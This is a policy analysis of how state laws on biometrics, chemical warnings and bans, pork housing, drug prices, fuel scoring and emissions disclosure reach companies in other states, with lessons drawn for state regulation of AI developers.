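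In 2010, Facebook began comparing faces in photos to suggest whom to tag, and it initially included Illinois users, who sued in 2015. Facebook agreed in January 2020 to pay $550 million, then raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether that was enough. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021. Damages of $1,000 for each of the nearly 7 million people in the class would have come to about $7 billion.

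In November 2021 Meta announced that it was shutting down Facebook's face recognition system worldwide and deleting the face data of more than a billion people. Illinois's law was probably one reason, but Meta cited wider public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It was also under a 2019 federal order that restricted new uses of face recognition. In October 2024, three months after settling a similar case with Texas for $1.4 billion, Meta announced tests of face recognition to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. It excluded Illinois, Texas, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the tests, apparently because it now preferred leaving out particular places to having one policy for the world.

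### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photos from websites and built a search engine that uses a picture of a person's face to find other photos of them. It had no relationship with most of the people in its database and no practical way to ask them for consent. In May 2020, Clearview stated in a lawsuit that it was canceling the accounts of private companies and of all customers in Illinois. Later that month, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a separate suit against it in an Illinois state court.

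The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. For five years, it also agreed to deny access to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, and to keep trying to filter out photos from Illinois. It had to offer Illinois residents a way to block searches for their faces. Police elsewhere could keep using the database, so Clearview kept its main business. Clearview had already said in 2020 that it would drop its private customers, but the nationwide ban made that decision binding. The ban also covered transactions between Clearview, a New York company, and customers in Texas, which an Illinois statute could hardly have prohibited.

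In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement of a separate class action against Clearview. The settlement gave people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then estimated at about $52 million. Clearview didn't have enough cash to pay an ordinary settlement.

European regulators have had less success. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. By late 2025 there was no sign that Clearview had paid any of these fines. The company argued that it had no offices or customers in the European Union and that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had ignored the fines. Britain's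 £7.5 million fine was still in dispute after an appeal tribunal ruled the same month that the regulator had jurisdiction.

A government can enforce a market-access rule by threatening to keep a company out of the market or seize its assets there, but neither threat means much to a company that has left and has nothing to seize. Illinois was in a stronger position than the Dutch regulator because the US Constitution generally requires New York's courts to enforce an Illinois judgment for damages, whereas American courts usually refuse to collect foreign governments' fines. Similarly, a state that won a judgment against an AI developer in Texas could generally have it enforced there, but a state that fined a Chinese developer with no American assets would be in much the same position as the Dutch regulator.

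### When a state court has power over a company elsewhere

Before a court can order a company to pay, it needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that defendant. A court always has jurisdiction over a company based in its state. Otherwise, as the law firm Reed Smith explains, jurisdiction depends on the relationship between the defendant, the state and the lawsuit. Clearview contested jurisdiction in Illinois and lost, partly because it had sold its service to police departments and companies there.

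*Briskin v. Shopify* involved a harder case, a website that treats everyone in the country alike. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought sportswear on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had secretly installed tracking software on his phone and used the data to build a profile of him that it sold to merchants. The trial court and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that California's federal courts had no power over Shopify. A larger group of Ninth Circuit judges reheard the case and reversed that result on April 21, 2025.

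According to Bloomberg Law, the court found that Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, that the claim arose from that conduct, and that it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. Shopify mainly argued that it did the same things in California as everywhere else. Earlier decisions had required "differential targeting", some sign that the company had singled out the state. The court abandoned that requirement, reasoning that companies could otherwise avoid being sued in any one state by operating in all of them. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the precedents the court overruled, including *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat*, which had protected the Polish operator of a video website from a lawsuit in the United States.

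The decision sent Briskin's case back to the trial court without deciding whether Shopify had broken any law. It binds only the federal courts in those nine states, which do not include Illinois or New York. *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), a law firm's alert, calls it an outlier and predicts that plaintiffs will cite it to try to sue online platforms in more places, particularly over privacy. Plaintiffs may not always succeed, because the court relied on the allegation that Shopify knew the phones it was tracking were in California.

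An AI developer that charges Californians for a chatbot, stores their conversations and knows where they are could hardly claim to have no contact with California. A developer that only publishes its model's weights has a better argument, because if an unrelated Nevada company downloads them and sells Californians a service based on them, the contact with California is mainly the Nevada company's.

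### What led to national change

Companies were most willing to make a change nationwide when most of its cost was fixed, as with a webpage that handles deletion requests. Opening the page to residents of every state also saved them from checking where people lived. They were less willing when each additional user who exercised a right reduced what they could sell.

Higher damages under Illinois's law give a company a stronger reason to change what it does in Illinois, but not by themselves a reason to change what it does in Ohio. The company owes damages only for people the law protects, so it can avoid them by switching the feature off in Illinois. Damages can lead to a national change when the company cannot easily tell which people are in the state, as with Clearview's photos, or when a lawsuit gives the other side enough leverage to bargain for one. Google, Ring and Sony could tell roughly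 where their customers were, and they excluded Illinois. xAI later made a state-specific version of its chatbot Grok for Minnesota.

Frontier AI laws contain both kinds of duty. Writing and publishing a safety policy is mostly a fixed cost, as building Microsoft's privacy tool was. A ban on a particular use of a deployed model is closer to Illinois's consent rule, because a developer can usually block that use by location.

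## Chemicals: California's warning law and state product bans

Private individuals can sue under California's Proposition 65, as they can under Illinois's biometric law, but Proposition 65 requires much less of companies. They can keep selling products that contain cancer-causing chemicals as long as they warn Californians first. Many manufacturers say they have changed their products anyway, often for the whole country.

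### How Proposition 65 works

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. The state adds some chemicals automatically when another authority, such as the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classifies them as hazardous. It adds others after a review by scientists it appoints.

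Once a chemical has been on the list for a year, businesses must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to it. Businesses with fewer than ten employees are exempt, according to *Businesses and Proposition 65*, a guide from the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency in charge of the list. A manufacturer's location makes no difference if its products reach Californians.

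The duty to warn depends on whether people are exposed to a listed chemical, not on whether the product contains it. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pesticides and Proposition 65* (2024) gives the example of lead in a computer's circuit board, which needs no warning because the lead does not reach the user. FoodChain ID's *California Proposition 65* sets out the thresholds. For cancer, a business need not warn if the exposure would cause at most one extra case among 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime. For reproductive harm, the exposure must be a thousand times lower than a level that has no observable effect. For example, if studies find no effect at 5 milligrams a day, the business must warn above 5 micrograms a day. OEHHA has worked out more than 300 such limits, called safe harbor levels. For any other listed chemical, the business must warn or prove that the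 exposure is low enough.

The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and any individual acting in the public interest can sue over a missing warning. OEHHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the maximum penalty as $2,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $912,500. A private plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and can also recover attorney's fees. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*, this has helped create a group of lawyers who specialize in these suits.

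Plaintiffs must send the company a notice 60 days before suing. *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka, 2026) counts more than 5,000 private notices in 2025. Relying on private plaintiffs gives California a lot of enforcement without many inspectors, and is one way for a state to make up for limited regulatory capacity.

### Why a warning can change the product

A warning costs very little to print, but it may put customers off. Suppose a company sells 10 million plastic water bottles a year, 1 million of them in California, and earns $2 on each. If a cancer warning puts off one Californian buyer in ten, the company loses $200,000 a year. Switching to a plastic that needs no warning would add one cent per bottle, or $100,000 for all 10 million. Switching only the California bottles would cost $10,000, plus perhaps $150,000 to make and store two kinds of bottle.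 The company's cheapest choice is to change all its bottles nationwide.

If the warning deterred only one buyer in fifty, it would cost the company $40,000, and the company would print the warning for California and keep the old plastic. Proposition 65 therefore affects products in other states mainly when a company would rather change the product than print a warning.

Researchers from UC Berkeley and the Silent Spring Institute, a research group in Massachusetts, held 32 interviews with managers at large manufacturers and retailers in more than a dozen industries. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% of the interviewees said the law had led businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81% said they used the law's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law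 also drove changes to products they sold outside California. Companies reformulated mainly because they hated the idea of putting a cancer warning on a product. Most preferred to remove a chemical entirely, although the law would have let them reduce it to the safe harbor level.

The interviews are better evidence of why companies reformulate than of how often they do. There were only 32, so 63% of the manufacturers is at most twenty people. Scientific American reports that the interviewees' companies included top-earning brands and leading makers of green cleaning products. A well-known brand has more to lose from a cancer warning than a maker of cheap phone cases, so the share is probably lower among manufacturers in general. Managers may also credit the law with changes they would have made anyway.

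Other changes come from lawsuits. OEHHA's *Proposition 65* (2025) describes a 2024 agreement in which dozens of clothing companies, including Asics and Hanesbrands, promised to remove bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, from their socks. In 1995 the attorney general settled with faucet manufacturers over lead that leached into drinking water.

### Chemicals in people's bodies

If companies reformulate for the whole country, people in other states should have less of the listed chemicals in their bodies. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for this effect in a federal health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year and tests their blood and urine. They followed 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California listed 11 of them during that period, so the researchers could compare levels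 of those 11 before and after listing, both in Californians and in other Americans.

Levels fell after listing for six of the 11 chemicals, including BPA and three phthalates, which soften plastic. The average change in California did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere for any of the 11.

One would expect this if companies had changed their products nationwide, but also if California's list had done nothing and something else had reduced exposure everywhere. A study like this normally uses people outside the state as a comparison group, on the assumption that the law did not affect them. They cannot be used that way here because the theory is that the law did affect them.

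A comparison with unlisted chemicals does not favor the law. Levels fell over time for 11 of the 15 chemicals that were not on the list during the survey period, a larger share than the six of 11 for listed chemicals. But the comparison is rough, partly because the federal survey tends to measure chemicals that people already worry about, so other pressures were reducing many of them. For instance, EPA had negotiated with manufacturers to phase out PFOS, one of a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals called PFAS, and its median level fell by 77% before California listed it.

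Comparing similar chemicals gives better evidence that the list mattered. California listed BPA in 2013, and its median level fell by 15% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds. Over the same period, the median level of bisphenol S (BPS), a close relative that was not on the list, rose by 20%. Levels of the phthalate DEHP fell after California listed it in 2003, while those of an unlisted relative, DiNP, rose. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level then fell by 65% between the same two survey rounds.

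A general move away from plastics would not explain why BPS rose as BPA fell, but campaigns against BPA might, since they also gave manufacturers a reason to find a substitute. The BPS figures cover only two survey rounds, and the average trend was not statistically significant. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they could rarely separate the law's influence from other influences. Their funding included payments from Proposition 65 lawsuits, which gave the Silent Spring Institute some interest in finding that the law works.

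Replacing a listed chemical also does not necessarily make a product safer. The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* reports that companies usually avoid substitutes that are also on the list but do not otherwise evaluate their safety. California later added BPS to the list, and businesses have had to warn about it since December 2024. Nearly a fifth of the 2025 notices concerned BPS, in products such as receipt paper, and the state is considering listing a wider group of bisphenols.

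### Warnings about everything

A company that fears a lawsuit can also put a warning on everything it sells. From 2018, it could use a short label that mentioned cancer or reproductive harm without naming a chemical. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes such labels on washing machines and refrigerators. It also quotes a customer who was told by a pet bed company that the company had to put the warning on every product. Between January 2019 and March 2023, the agency wrote to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short label, to ask which chemicals their warnings were for. Most did not identify any exposure likely to require a warning.

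Such warnings tell shoppers little and can weaken the incentive to change products. In the water bottle example, a buyer who sees the same warning on every brand has no reason to avoid this company's bottle, so the company loses few sales by warning and keeps the old plastic. OEHHA responded by requiring short labels to name at least one chemical. That rule took effect in January 2025, and businesses have three years to change their labels.

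### Warnings and free speech

Federal courts have also limited what California can make companies say. Under the First Amendment, a government can fairly easily require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its product if the requirement is not unduly burdensome. For other statements, the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and burdens speech no more than necessary.

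The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a case about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California had listed glyphosate because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. EPA and most other regulators that had studied the chemical disagreed with that classification. California argued that its warning was literally true and offered a longer version that mentioned the disagreement. The court ruled two to one that even the longer version made companies take the state's side in an unresolved scientific dispute. It noted that California could publicize its view in other ways, such as on the internet.

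California has since lost or conceded several cases over its warnings. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 a federal court permanently barred the attorney general and private plaintiffs from enforcing warnings about acrylamide in food, where it can form during frying or baking, and that the attorney general appealed that June. Wagner and colleagues describe another 2025 ruling that struck down cancer warnings about titanium dioxide in cosmetics. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the attorney general had conceded that cancer warnings about diethanolamine, an ingredient in personal care products, violate the First Amendment.

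Warnings about lead are much easier to defend in court because hardly anyone disputes that lead is harmful. Experts disagree about many of AI's risks, so a state that made developers label their models as a possible cause of mass deaths would probably face the same objection as California did over glyphosate. xAI has already made free-speech claims against AI laws in California and Colorado. A requirement that developers state what tests they ran is easier to defend because it does not make them endorse a prediction.

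### Minnesota's ban and Europe's registration rule

A product ban avoids most of these free-speech problems because it does not make the manufacturer say anything. In 2023, Minnesota passed Amara's Law, which bans products with intentionally added PFAS, chemicals that make surfaces repel water and grease. Since January 1, 2025, the ban has covered 11 categories of product. One is cookware, which includes grills and baking sheets as well as pots and pans, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Bans on PFAS in Cookware*. In 2032, the ban extends to nearly all products, except where the state decides that PFAS are still unavoidable.

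Minnesota defines PFAS as any organic chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. A pan manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by switching to a slightly different PFAS, the way other manufacturers apparently switched from BPA to BPS.

A trade group, the Cookware Sustainability Alliance, sued within days of the ban taking effect. In its complaint, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Cookware association sues Minnesota over PFAS ban, calling it unconstitutional*, the group said manufacturers would have to leave Minnesota or treat its rule as the national standard. But a company with a broad product range could send stainless steel and cast iron pans to Minnesota and keep selling PFAS-coated ones in Wisconsin. Minnesota has less than 2% of the country's population, so such a company has little reason to change its whole range for that state alone. It would have more reason if many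 states passed similar bans, but ArentFox Schiff says the industry has won exemptions for cookware elsewhere.

The Alliance argued that the ban violated the dormant Commerce Clause. It also challenged, on free-speech and other grounds, a future requirement to report PFAS to the state. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim refused to suspend the law, finding that it does not discriminate against out-of-state interests (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Defeats Cookware Group’s Effort to Halt State PFAS Law* (2025)). He dismissed the case that August (Bergeson and Hutton, *Federal Court Grants Minnesota’s Motion to Dismiss Challenge to Its PFAS Ban* (2025)). These trial court rulings do not bind other courts, but they suggest that a state can ban sales of a product within its borders even if companies elsewhere bear much of the cost.

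The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, bars a company from making or importing a tonne or more of a chemical a year until it has registered the chemical with the European Chemicals Agency and filed data on its properties and hazards. Larger volumes require more tests. Testing is mostly a fixed cost, and a company can use the results in other countries too. Substitutes need their own registration, so a manufacturer has less to gain by switching to a chemical that nobody has studied. REACH also lets consumers ask whether a product contains a substance of very high concern, but few do. *Do consumers care about substances of very high concern in articles?* reports that only 4% of a group of highly motivated survey participants made such requests.

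### What a regulator has to check

Enforcing a warning law requires estimating how much of a chemical gets from the product into the user, which is harder than detecting the chemical in the product. California leaves much of this work to businesses and private plaintiffs, but it still has to set the safe harbor levels, and it has done so for fewer than half the entries on its list. OEHHA's new director hoped to increase the agency's capacity to set more (DeMuro, 2025, *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*). The agency usually does not know why a company has printed a warning, because companies don't have to explain.

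Compliance with Minnesota's ban is easier to check. An official can buy a pan in Minneapolis and have a laboratory test the coating for fluorine. Showing that the manufacturer added PFAS intentionally is harder, because traces can come from machinery or packaging, and the official may need the supplier's records. The state also needs scientific expertise to decide which chemicals and products to include before it passes a ban.

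A rule like REACH needs more expertise after it takes effect, because officials have to judge whether each company ran the right tests and reported the results honestly. Otherwise, companies can comply by submitting poor data.

No test like the fluorine test can show how a developer trained an AI model. If a state required safety test results before deployment, it would need people who could judge whether the tests were hard enough, and many of those people work for the developers.

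## Pork, fuel and corporate emissions: conditions on what happens in other states

California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in small pens, even though laboratory tests of the meat can't show how much room the mothers had. Nearly all of those pigs come from other states. The pork industry took the ban to the Supreme Court and lost in 2023. The case is the closest precedent for a state rule on how developers train AI models, because the conduct California objects to takes place before the sale and outside California.

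### How Proposition 12 works

Many American pig farmers keep pregnant sows in metal stalls too narrow to turn around in. California voters passed Proposition 12 in 2018 to keep pork produced this way out of the state's shops. *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) explains that selling whole pork meat in California is a crime and a civil violation unless the pig's mother had 24 square feet of space and could turn around without touching the enclosure. The rule covers cuts such as bacon, ribs and loin, but not sausage.

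The ban applies to whoever sells the meat in California. A farmer in Iowa does not break California law by keeping sows in stalls, and California cannot send inspectors to a farm that refuses to let them in. But the state's regulations require a farm to hold a certificate before its pork can go to California. To get one, the farmer has to let the state or an approved private inspector visit, then allow further visits every year. Slaughterhouses and distributors must keep records that trace the meat back to certified farms. California can therefore have farms in other states inspected, because farmers who want Californian customers consent to it.

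California raises very few pigs. In court, the pork industry said that the state consumed about 13% of the nation's pork and that almost all of it came from elsewhere. Farmers in other states would therefore bear most of the initial cost of new pens, although they had no vote on the proposition. How much of this they could pass on to Californian shoppers was harder to predict.

### Prices and supply since 2024

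California began enforcing the rule in stages in July 2023 and in full on January 1, 2024. UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, reported that prices initially rose 16% for bacon and 41% for loin relative to the rest of the country, but expected the lasting effect to be smaller.

Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, compared store prices in California with those in the rest of the country, leaving out Massachusetts, which has a similar law. Loin was 2% cheaper in California before Proposition 12 and averaged 29.8% more expensive in the two years after full enforcement. Bacon went from 7.9% more expensive to 24.1%. Sausage was 8.6% more expensive in California both before and after, which is good evidence that the law, rather than a general rise in Californian food prices, caused the other increases.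 Californians also bought less pork, and their share of the pork sold in American stores fell from 8.5% to 7.1%.

Wholesale figures give a rough idea of how much of the industry converted. Pork sold as compliant averaged 5.3% of reported wholesale volume and never exceeded about 7.2%. Farmers seem to have converted roughly enough to supply California and Massachusetts and then stopped. The share of farms that changed their pens may be somewhat higher, because packers can sell sausage meat and other products from compliant sows' offspring as ordinary pork. Some farmers had started earlier for other reasons. The industry told the courts that about 28% of it had already moved pregnant sows into some form of group housing, though not all of that housing met California's standard.

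So the industry makes a state-specific version of pork, with its own certificates, records and price. Larger pens add a cost to every pig, so converting the whole country would cost far more than keeping two supply chains. Lwin and colleagues put the extra cost to shoppers in California and Massachusetts at $403 million, including $185 million from the wholesale premium on compliant pork. If that premium applied to all pork instead of about one-twentieth of it, the cost would be around $3.5 billion over the same period. This estimate is too high, because part of the premium comes from scarcity and from keeping the meat separate, but even a quarter of it would be more than twice the extra amount shoppers pay now.

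The gap between store prices in California and elsewhere grew almost three times as much as the wholesale premium, and Lwin and colleagues attribute 54% of the extra cost to shoppers to what happens after the meat leaves the packing plant. They measured only the gap between states, so they cannot say whether prices also rose in Ohio. But with so little of the supply converted, there is no obvious reason for Ohioans to be paying much more.

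### What the Supreme Court decided

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Its main target is protectionism, and courts almost always strike down laws that favor local businesses over outside ones.

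Under Pike balancing, a test named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an evenhanded law, but only if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, although the company already had a packing plant just across the border in California. A new plant would have cost about $200,000, and Arizona would have gained only its name on the crates. The Supreme Court struck down the order.

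In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated farmers in California and other states alike, but argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids any state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. They relied on three older cases about prices. In one, New York had required liquor distillers to promise that they charged no less in other states than in New York, which in effect let New York set prices in those states.

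All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, read the older cases as being about protectionism, since in each one the state had tried to take away a price advantage held by outside sellers or buyers. He added that a great many state laws, including ordinary safety and tax laws, affect what people do in other states, and that the producers' rule would put all of them in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), the decision narrows the doctrine by refusing to create such a rule against laws that do not discriminate.

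The producers also argued that Proposition 12 failed Pike balancing. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on why.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the complaint describe a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can judges weigh such a burden against a moral benefit? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
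| Should the Pike claim go ahead? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

A majority thus thought the burden might be substantial, and a larger majority, including Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought courts could weigh it against the law's benefits. The producers lost because Sotomayor and Kagan disagreed with them about the burden, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with them about the burden, did not think courts could do the weighing. A company could still win if it shows a heavier burden or challenges a law whose benefit is easier to measure than preventing cruelty.

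Chief Justice John Roberts took the burden seriously mainly because the producers claimed that even farmers with no customers in California would have to convert, since a pig passes through several companies and ends up as dozens of products sold in many states. Judges have to assume that such claims are true at that stage of a lawsuit. Sales figures since 2024 do not support this claim, because about 95% of wholesale pork still moves through the ordinary channels. In a future case about another product, a judge might be more skeptical of a company that says it cannot separate its supply.

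### What footnote 1 leaves open

The producers also cited *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that let the state block takeover offers for certain companies. Illinois could have stopped a Delaware company from buying shares from people in other states who had no connection to Illinois. Four justices thought Illinois was trying to regulate transactions wholly outside the state.

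In the first footnote of the Ross opinion, Gorsuch distinguished the Illinois law from Proposition 12. He wrote that the Illinois law directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state, and that the pork producers did not claim Proposition 12 did so. He added that the problem with such a law might lie less in the Commerce Clause than in other constitutional limits on the reach of a state's authority. He did not say what those limits are or how much connection is enough.

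Companies that challenge state laws regulating conduct outside the state now usually start with the footnote. xAI makes such a challenge in its suit against Colorado's AI law.

### Discrimination is still the easiest way to lose

Proposition 12 itself is still partly open to challenge. Triumph Foods, a Missouri pork company, has challenged an exception for meat sold on the premises of a federally inspected plant in California. A packer with plants only in Missouri cannot use the exception. Neeley reports that 34 of the country's 1,118 federally inspected pork plants are in California. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of Triumph's claims but let this one continue, finding that Ross did not rule it out. A court in Massachusetts had already struck down an identical exception in that state's law but left the ban on sales in place.

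Congress could also end the dispute, since the dormant Commerce Clause leaves it free to decide which state trade rules to allow. *The Meat Industry's Tireless Effort to Keep Live Pigs in Coffins* (Groz, 2026) describes the Save Our Bacon Act, a bill that would override many state and local standards for producing and selling meat and dairy. The bill had not become law as of July 2026.

### Drug prices and gold coins

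Minnesota reached the limit on such conditions in 2025. Two years earlier, it had barred manufacturers from excessively raising the prices of generic drugs that ended up with Minnesota patients, and from withdrawing a drug from the state to avoid the price limit. The manufacturers were mostly based elsewhere and sold to wholesalers outside Minnesota, which then sold the drugs to Minnesota pharmacies. Minnesota was therefore regulating the price in a deal between, say, a New Jersey manufacturer and an Ohio wholesaler.

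The manufacturers' trade group, the Association for Accessible Medicines, sued, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled in its favor in June 2025. Kobes (2025), writing for the court in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, held that Minnesota was controlling the price of out-of-state sales, not just affecting out-of-state business. O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls the decision one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject since Ross. Minnesota asked for a rehearing (Minnesota Attorney General's *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025)), but by November both sides had agreed to end the case, according to U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order and Final Judgment* (2025).

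Proposition 12 and the Minnesota law both put pressure on companies in other states because of what reaches local customers, but they differ in whom the state can punish and for what. California punishes the sale of noncompliant pork within California, and a farmer and a packer in Iowa can agree on any terms. Minnesota could fine a manufacturer for a sale between companies in two other states.

The same court decided *Styczinski v. Arnold* in 2022, before *Ross*. Minnesota required dealers in gold and silver coins to register, post a bond and follow rules of conduct. Once a Minnesota dealer did enough business, the law applied to all its trades, including those entirely in other states. The court held that Minnesota could not regulate those trades. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), about a California law that gave artists 5% of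 the price when a Californian resold their work. It held that California could not require that payment on a sale in New York just because the seller lived in California.

These two cases matter for AI because most leading developers have their headquarters in California. A state has a lot of power over companies based there, but the rulings suggest that a company's headquarters alone do not entitle the state to regulate every deal the company makes with customers elsewhere. A California law setting the terms a San Francisco developer must offer customers in Texas would be legally weaker than one covering the service it offers Californians.

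Some other courts have ruled more favorably on drug-price laws, so the law is now unsettled. Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts two of the cases. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland law much like Minnesota's. But in September 2025, Kendall (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025) refused to block an Illinois law that the same trade group had challenged on the same theory. The group appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where Illinois filed its brief in July 2026 (Illinois Attorney General's *Brief of Defendant-Appellee* (2026)).

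Connecticut's law caps the prices of some drugs that manufacturers and distributors sell in the state, starting in January 2026. The wholesalers' trade group asked a federal court to suspend the law before it took effect, but the court refused in December 2025 (*Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025)). The Second Circuit upheld that refusal on October 20, 2026 (Law360, *2nd Circ. Won't Block Connecticut Drug Price Cap*). This may not contradict the Minnesota ruling, because wholesalers deliver drugs to a state's pharmacies, so a cap on their prices is more likely to govern a sale in the state than a cap on what manufacturers charge wholesalers.

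### Scoring fuel by how it was made

California's low-carbon fuel standard shows that a state can take account of production elsewhere without banning anything. The rule assigns each fuel a score, in grams of greenhouse gas per unit of energy, that covers growing the crop, running the refinery, transporting the fuel and burning it. Two chemically identical tanks of ethanol can have different scores because one distillery ran on coal and the other on natural gas. Suppliers earn credits for fuel that scores below the year's limit and have to obtain credits for fuel that scores above it.

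Suppose the limit is 90 grams per megajoule. A supplier that sells 100 million megajoules of ethanol with a score of 100 exceeds the limit by 10 grams per megajoule, or 1,000 tonnes in total. Another supplier that sells 50 million megajoules with a score of 70 is under the limit by 20 grams per megajoule, which gives it 1,000 tonnes of credits to sell. The first supplier can keep selling its ethanol if it buys those credits. An Iowa distillery that switches away from coal can therefore sell to Californian suppliers at a better price.

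Fuel producers and farm groups argued that the scores discriminated against the Midwest and that California was regulating factories in other states. A trial judge agreed with them in 2011. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the scores reflected real differences in emissions, not state lines. Some Brazilian sugarcane ethanol scored better than ethanol made from corn in California, despite the long journey. The dissenting judge thought California had discriminated by using a fuel's place of origin to calculate its score.

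On the claim about regulating other states, the majority noted that the standard did not govern ethanol sold and used outside California or punish anyone for transactions completed elsewhere. It held that a state may try to influence what producers do in other states as long as it does so through the terms on which they can sell within its borders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014, and its 2023 opinion in Ross rests on much the same distinction.

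The standard may do less for the climate than its legal success suggests. An ethanol company with one clean distillery and one dirty one can send the clean ethanol to California and the rest to Nevada, and earn a better price without changing how it makes either. It has a reason to clean up the dirty distillery only when Californian demand for clean ethanol exceeds what the clean one can supply. California's quota for electric cars has the same weakness.

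A more recent case involved PacifiCorp, a power company with customers in several states. Washington State makes large emitters of greenhouse gases pay for their emissions, and PacifiCorp complained that the program raised prices for customers outside Washington. A divided Ninth Circuit panel refused to revive its claims in August 2026 because the company had not plausibly shown discrimination against interstate trade, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Wash. In PacifiCorp Carbon Law Regs Fight*.

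### Asking companies about emissions worldwide

In 2023 California passed two laws that require large companies to publish information, including about what they do outside the state. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 applies to those with more than $500 million. The revenue can come from anywhere. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites estimates that SB 253 would cover more than 5,300 companies and SB 261 more than 10,000.

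SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in three groups, called scopes:

- Scope 1 is what comes from sources the company owns or controls.
- Scope 2 is what comes from making the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else connected with its business, including suppliers' factories, employees' commutes and customers' use of its products.

The definitions of Scopes 1 and 2 apply "regardless of location", so a company with a factory in Ohio and a shop in Sacramento has to report the factory's emissions. SB 261 requires a report every two years on how climate change threatens the company's finances and what the company is doing in response.

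Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, and Judge Otis Wright dismissed their dormant Commerce Clause claims in February 2025. He reasoned that SB 261 treats Californian and other companies alike, and that having to spend money to comply does not by itself substantially burden interstate trade. The groups also objected that companies just below the revenue threshold, including Californian ones, are exempt, but they did not explain how this burdened trade. Wright found that he had no jurisdiction over the same claims against SB 253, so he did not decide whether a state may demand worldwide emissions figures.

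The groups did better with their free speech claim. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to enforce Scope 1 and 2 reporting but held that Scope 3 reporting and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about the company's own operations that investors can use. States can regulate commercial speech more easily. The majority compared the reports to product warnings.

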